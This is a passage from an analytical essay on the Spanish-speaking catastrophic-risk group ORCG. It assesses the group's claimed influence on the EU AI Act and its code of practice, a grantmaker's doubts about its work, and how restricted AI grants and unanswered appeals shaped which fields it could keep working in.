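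The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because several of these ideas were already in the negotiations. As Bas acknowledged, the Parliament's draft asked the AI Office to issue guidelines on thresholds for large training runs. The Parliament and the Council had also included open-source models in their versions. Bas drew on other groups' proposals too, including for the AI Office. ORCG may have strengthened the case for these measures or helped a negotiator understand them, but the Act could easily have contained most of them anyway.

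ORCG has described its role in the EU AI Act in different ways. In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, it welcomes the rules on evaluation, risk reduction and incidents, and says it contributed information to the formula that ties duties to criteria such as compute. In its theory of change, it makes the stronger claim that legislators adopted several of its proposals. The retrospective's claim is easier to defend, because neither document quotes a negotiator or identifies a clause that began with ORCG.

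ORCG had some access to policymakers. In 2023 it reported being in touch with a member of the Parliament and with an expert who was due to oversee discussions on foundation models that September. García del Blanco's foreword supports the general claim that it had a contact in the Parliament, but ORCG's own account is the only evidence that its advice affected the law. All three papers it presents as its contributions are in English, so its specialisation in Spanish probably mattered less here than its Spanish contacts.

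After the Act became law, ORCG turned to how companies would comply with it. The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. ORCG reports that it joined several of the working groups that helped draft the code, but it does not identify any wording it supplied. About a thousand people and organisations took part, so even an active participant's effect would be hard to trace.

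The Commission published the finished code in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, which is closer to what Bas had wanted. Many other groups had asked for the same thing.

According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Policy has gone further in Europe than in Argentina, since part of the Act already applies, and Latin American bills have borrowed from it. But ORCG's share in the European result is much less certain, because the EU would have been writing an AI law without ORCG, whereas hardly anyone else was asking Argentina to plan for nuclear winter.

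### A grantmaker's doubt

In 2023, while both efforts were under way, ORCG sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors can question applicants in public. One grantmaker liked the senior staff and thought the projects were reasonable and had fairly clear theories of change. They could easily imagine the projects leading to valuable policies in the countries concerned, and those policies then spreading elsewhere.

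ORCG addressed its reply to "Joel", probably Joel Becker, who works at the AI evaluation group METR. Becker is also a Manifund regrantor, someone with a budget to give to projects they choose. Identifying him as "Joel" is based on the first name and the role, and his public list of donations includes none to ORCG.

In the comment, the grantmaker asked ORCG to consider the 95th-percentile version of its projects, meaning one that turned out better than 95% of the possible outcomes. Even then, the grantmaker did not feel that the work would address "the most important bottlenecks" in AI and biosecurity. The grantmaker suggested that ORCG's main value might instead come from mentoring junior staff or building a Spanish-speaking movement around these risks. The grantmaker was optimistic about mentoring but unsure how to value movement-building, and asked how ORCG would look if it made either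 its main goal.

The five steps in ORCG's theory of change cover a policy's progress through government, but not how much the policy affects the risk of a catastrophe. A policy can therefore pass through all five and still make little difference to that risk.

In its reply on Manifund, ORCG based its confidence on its partnerships with governments and institutions, the neglect of its field, its well-trained team from several countries, and its growing knowledge of where each subject was most promising. In its 95th-percentile scenario, the most promising countries would include ORCG's best ideas in their national plans, ORCG would have a large network of allies and stable funding, and the Spanish-speaking public would be aware of global catastrophic risks.

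Most of that describes success for ORCG, without explaining what the main bottlenecks are or how much danger the policies would remove. The examples don't explain this either. For biosecurity, ORCG offered its report on monitoring new diseases in Guatemala, which could help contain a natural outbreak but does little about a deliberately engineered one. For AI, it cited its contacts in the EU negotiations. The proposals Bas published soon afterwards were a better example, because they targeted the developers of the most powerful models.

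ORCG also mentioned the chapter it was drafting for Argentina. The grantmaker had not listed food among the fields with bottlenecks that no one was addressing, and ORCG could have made a strong reply by citing the lives that Argentine food exports might save. The final plan no longer includes the example.

ORCG's answers on mentoring were much more specific. García and Sevilla both trained the staff, and ORCG had written its own teaching modules. It said that people with little knowledge of the field had begun contributing to high-quality reports within a couple of months. With more money, it could turn the modules into a programme for outsiders, recruit from its essay contest, and hold talks and workshops at universities. It said it did not know whether to put movement-building ahead of its other work.

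ORCG admitted that it had little capacity to expand the mentoring, because García and Sevilla had other jobs and limited time. More money could pay for more trainees, but the mentoring, which the grantmaker found the most promising part of ORCG's work, still depended on those two people.

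## Who has funded ORCG and how its strategy changed

Lack of money limited most of ORCG's work as much as García's and Sevilla's lack of time limited the mentoring. In December 2022, Sevilla sought $733,000 for the following year, or about $61,000 a month. The organisation he was running early in 2023 was much smaller and could stay open for another month on $10,000.

Sevilla was also looking for a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for a project with no charitable status of its own. ORCG found one in the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland. The donation site Every.org lists ORCG under its old name, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, as a project of the trust, which makes gifts tax-deductible for American donors. This arrangement doesn't make the trust one of ORCG's funders.

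### Living on private gifts

When Sevilla and colleagues introduced the new team on 3 March 2023, they had enough money to operate for three months. They planned to use that time to write a report about food in a nuclear winter, and to start work on AI and biosecurity only if they received more funding.

In practice they started sooner. ORCG published its report on Argentina and its proposals for Spain's AI sandbox on 27 April, according to Bas's list of posts on the EA Forum. A full report on AI in Spain followed in June, and work on laboratories and on disease in Guatemala came out in August and September.

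In a summer 2023 appeal, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales said that its major fundraising efforts had failed and that only "incredibly generous donations by private individuals" had kept it running. It did not name the funders that had turned it down or give their reasons. It asked for $87,000 to cover salaries and running costs from October 2023 to March 2024, or $14,500 a month, about a quarter of the budget Sevilla had hoped for. Without the money, the team would have to wrap up its projects and pause by the end of September.

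The pause does not seem to have happened. ORCG sent its position paper to the AI Act negotiators in October, reviewed its year in December and was recruiting again in February 2024. Someone must have funded this work, but it is unclear how much of the $87,000 ORCG managed to raise, or from whom.

A few supporters have written publicly about donating to ORCG. In *Join Tessa to support Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)*, a donor says she gave after reading the review of 2023, which she thought showed the potential for more work on catastrophic risks in languages other than English. On Manifund, the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who had about $50,000 to give away, considered giving ORCG "a large chunk of it". He thought its research was somewhat valuable and expected it to strengthen the effective altruism community in Spain and Latin America. He acknowledged the possible argument that ORCG fell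 below the usual bar for funding but did not find it convincing. He later wrote that he was still excited about ORCG, but his itemised donations do not include one to it. He gave $40,550 in total through the site, across nine projects, so any gift to ORCG there would have been modest.

These donors liked ORCG partly for its language and region. As far as anyone can tell, their gifts came without conditions, unlike the funding that followed.

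### Grants for AI

ORCG's largest known institutional funder is Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $110,000, probably in March 2024, for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. At the spending rate ORCG had planned for the previous winter, the grant would have covered the whole organisation's costs for more than seven months. But it was restricted to this work, so ORCG could not spend it on food or disease projects.

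An undated ORCG job advertisement shows the kind of work such grants pay for. ORCG wanted an officer to turn research into policy in Europe and Latin America, with an emphasis on AI. The grant covers the same field and nearly the same territory. The officer's duties included setting indicators to judge whether governments carried out the policies ORCG suggested, a kind of follow-up missing from ORCG's list of products.

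ORCG received a second grant in October 2024, when Good Ventures awarded it $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website of curated information on AI risk scenarios (Good Ventures, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, 2024). Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy expects the site to improve AI policy decisions by giving policymakers and researchers accessible, high-quality information.

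The website mainly helps officials understand a risk, and it can do so in many countries at once. It fits oddly with ORCG's earlier case for itself, since it doesn't give officials a proposal tailored to their country or a personal contact. The website could be a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes ORCG's work more like the general information services that other AI groups already provide.

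In December 2024, ORCG still described AI Risk Explorer as something it had "formulated". The funders explain the site's purpose, but neither reports how many people use it or whether it has affected a decision, and its current state is uncertain. If the two-year grant began when it was awarded, it ended in October 2026, and keeping the site up to date would now require a renewal or other funding.

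The third source was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and manages its own funds. In its review of 2024, ORCG credits Longview with supporting its work drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI, but gives no sum. That year, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave $733,000 to six European civil society organisations that had been invited to help draft the code, an average of about $122,000 each. The total matches Sevilla's 2022 target by coincidence. Longview did not name the six in its announcement. ORCG was probably one of them, since it worked on the code that year with Longview's support, but Longview also recommends grants to private donors and could have supported ORCG that way.

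Longview said it chose these groups because advising the people who would put the AI Act into effect was important and easy to explain to donors. It also said that the groups would be more credible if they did not depend on a single interest, and that the fund could pay them quickly. These reasons suit a drafting process with a deadline, so this money, too, was tied to a temporary task.

### Two appeals for everything else

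The two Open Philanthropy grants totaled $322,510, enough to pay for ORCG's AI work through 2025. Its work on food, pandemics and general risk management had no such support. Shortly before the first grant, ORCG had written in its theory of change that it needed to be able to shift resources as circumstances changed. Restricted grants made that much harder, because ORCG could not spend money left over from the website on a report about Brazilian farming.

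On 11 November 2024, ORCG asked for funding for six projects in the three unfunded fields and warned that, without it, most of its 2025 plans in those fields would very probably stop. On 30 April 2025, it published a shorter emergency appeal with three projects.

| Field | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biosecurity | Mexican hospitals' response to Covid-19; training needs under the Biological Weapons Convention; pandemics and the North American trade agreement: $85,000–140,000 | Biosecurity workshop in Mexico: $38,000–78,000 |
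| Food without sunlight | Report on Brazil; exercise with Argentine decision-makers: $95,000–145,000 | Report, policy briefs and advocacy in Brazil: $50,000–85,000 |
| General risk management | Handbook on the OECD's framework for emerging risks: $100,000–150,000 | Work with four national delegations to the OECD: $60,000–250,000 |
| Total | $280,000–435,000 | $148,000–413,000 |

ORCG wanted at least $55,000 within a month, to find out whether funders cared enough about this work for it to continue. That minimum would have paid for a small project in Brazil or a workshop in Mexico, but not both, and it would not have covered even the cheapest version of the OECD project, so an appeal that only met the minimum could have left two of the three fields without money.

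The change in the list reflects a change in strategy. In November, four of the six projects were reports or papers and a fifth was a handbook. By April, ORCG was mostly offering direct work with governments and professionals. It planned to help the OECD delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply the framework through foresight workshops, simulation exercises, lists of priorities and adaptable plans. This would take ORCG further along its own five steps than another publication would. The project covered risks from advanced AI as well as new pandemics, which may have made it more appealing to funders interested in AI.

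ORCG kept Brazil on the list, with a higher price and a more specific aim. In November it had proposed to study Brazil's weaknesses and possible solutions, arguing that the country could be essential to feeding Latin America after a nuclear war or a huge eruption. By April it saw the revision of Brazil's national risk plan as a chance to influence policy. It wanted the government to add a loss of sunlight to its list of risks and adopt a response plan. The approach was nearly the same as ORCG's in Argentina, with an advocacy campaign added. The work would also have begun to fill the gap on Brazil in ORCG's regional report.

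In April, ORCG requested no funding for Argentina, the country where its food work had gone furthest. In November it had still been seeking up to $85,000 for an exercise in which Argentine decision-makers would practise responding to a loss of sunlight, which suggests that the exercise listed among its 2024 events had not involved them. ORCG does not explain the omission, but the change of government had removed its best-known ally.

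The biosecurity workshop grew out of ORCG's 2024 survey of professionals in nine Latin American countries, who named training and stronger regulation as their top needs. The workshop would train people to identify biological threats and map local risks, and would produce free teaching materials. It would address the survey's findings more directly than another paper on training needs, and it was the cheapest of the three April projects.

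### The case for a balanced portfolio

In November, ORCG argued that concentrating on one danger leaves people exposed to the others. It welcomed the "funding boom for AI safety" but feared that the boom would overshadow equally important fields, and it presented its own mix of work as a balanced portfolio.

This is a reasonable argument for the world to spread its spending across different risks, since money for AI safety does nothing to feed people after a nuclear war. But not every organisation has to cover several risks for that to happen. A team as small as ORCG might do better by specialising and leaving the other risks to groups that know them well.

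There may be no other group in ORCG's region to take over its work. In 2023, ORCG claimed to be the only Spanish-speaking organisation working on global catastrophic risks as a field. That claim is now too strong for AI, but it remains more plausible for food after a loss of sunlight. If ORCG stopped its food work, ALLFED could continue the research from abroad, but Latin American governments might have no nearby group urging them to act on it. ORCG's own reasoning about neglect therefore favours prioritising food over AI, rather than giving every risk equal effort.

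In its emergency appeal, ORCG argued instead that rapid progress in AI made its other work more urgent, because AI could raise tensions between states, undermine nuclear deterrence, speed up the design of biological weapons and make it easier to attack infrastructure. This was probably a better argument for donors who already worried about AI, since they could see food reserves and disease surveillance as protection against its effects. But it also made the other fields sound more dependent on AI than they are, since most of the danger from an ordinary pandemic or a volcanic eruption would exist without it.

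The AI boom is only one possible reason why the other projects lacked funders. Longview, for instance, supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and reports that philanthropic spending on nuclear policy has fallen by half, to less than $40 million a year. But its nuclear programme tries to stop arms races and escalation, while ORCG plans for food production after a war. Such a proposal can be a poor fit for both a nuclear funder, who wants to prevent the war, and an ordinary food charity, which deals with hunger now. Some funders may also have doubted the projects, as the grantmaker on Manifund did.

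### After the emergency appeal

It is unclear whether ORCG raised the $55,000. The only comment on the November appeal was an automatic summary from the EA Forum's team, and the April appeal drew none. Donors may have replied privately, so the lack of comments is only weak evidence that the appeals failed. A year after the emergency appeal, Bas's forum profile still listed him as AI policy lead at ORCG and showed nothing newer that he had co-written. He may have published elsewhere, and his colleagues may have published work of their own. It is also unclear what ORCG has done since April 2025 and whether it is still operating in late 2026.

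| Date | Sought | Known to have been received | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $733,000 | Unknown | All operations in 2023 |
| Summer 2023 | $87,000 | Private gifts, total unknown | Salaries and running costs, October 2023 to March 2024 |
| Probably March 2024 | Unknown | $110,000 from Open Philanthropy | AI policy and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America only |
| 2024 | Unknown | Longview support, sum unknown | Work on the EU code of practice |
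| October 2024 | Unknown | $212,510 over two years, recommended by Open Philanthropy | AI Risk Explorer only |
| November 2024 | $280,000–435,000 | Unknown | Six projects on pandemics, food and risk management |
| April 2025 | $148,000–413,000 (minimum $55,000) | Unknown | OECD delegations, Brazil, biosecurity training |

### Whether funders redirected ORCG

ORCG was already publishing on AI before its first known AI grant, so the timing does not support the idea that funders turned a general organisation into an AI one. Torres and colleagues list eleven reports, academic papers and policy documents for 2023. Six are about AI, and all six came before that grant. For 2024, when the AI grants arrived, ORCG lists nine works of the same kinds, some carried over from the year before, and four are about AI. These counts treat a short paper and a long report as equal, but they give no sign that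 ORCG dropped its other subjects once it had money for AI.

The alternative explanation is that ORCG followed the best opportunities. Spain's AI sandbox and its EU presidency gave a Spanish-speaking group unusual access in 2023, and the code of practice did so again in 2024. Longview funded the work on the code because the groups had been invited to take part, so in that case the opportunity came before the funding. ORCG may still have expected AI work to attract funders when it chose to do so much of it. Outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered without seeing its rejected applications.

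But openings alone don't explain why ORCG's work outside AI was at risk in 2025. ORCG thought it had good openings in Brazil and at the OECD, and it tried twice to pay for work outside AI. In March 2023, when it had only three months of money left and could choose freely, it put food first. Its leadership also didn't pass to someone with a special interest in AI. Sevilla co-wrote ORCG's forum posts until February 2024 but not its later appeals. By the end of that year ORCG was calling García its director, and Manifund's *Juan B. García Martínez* lists that title alongside his food research at ALLFED.

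Most likely, ORCG moved into AI because opportunities arose there, and funders' decisions then determined which fields it could keep working in. Its stated priorities stayed broad, but by 2025 only a narrow range of its work was secure. Staff budgets for 2024 and 2025 would best test this explanation, because they would show whether staff working on food or disease moved to AI when the grants came in, or whether ORCG hired new people for AI and ran out of money for its other work.
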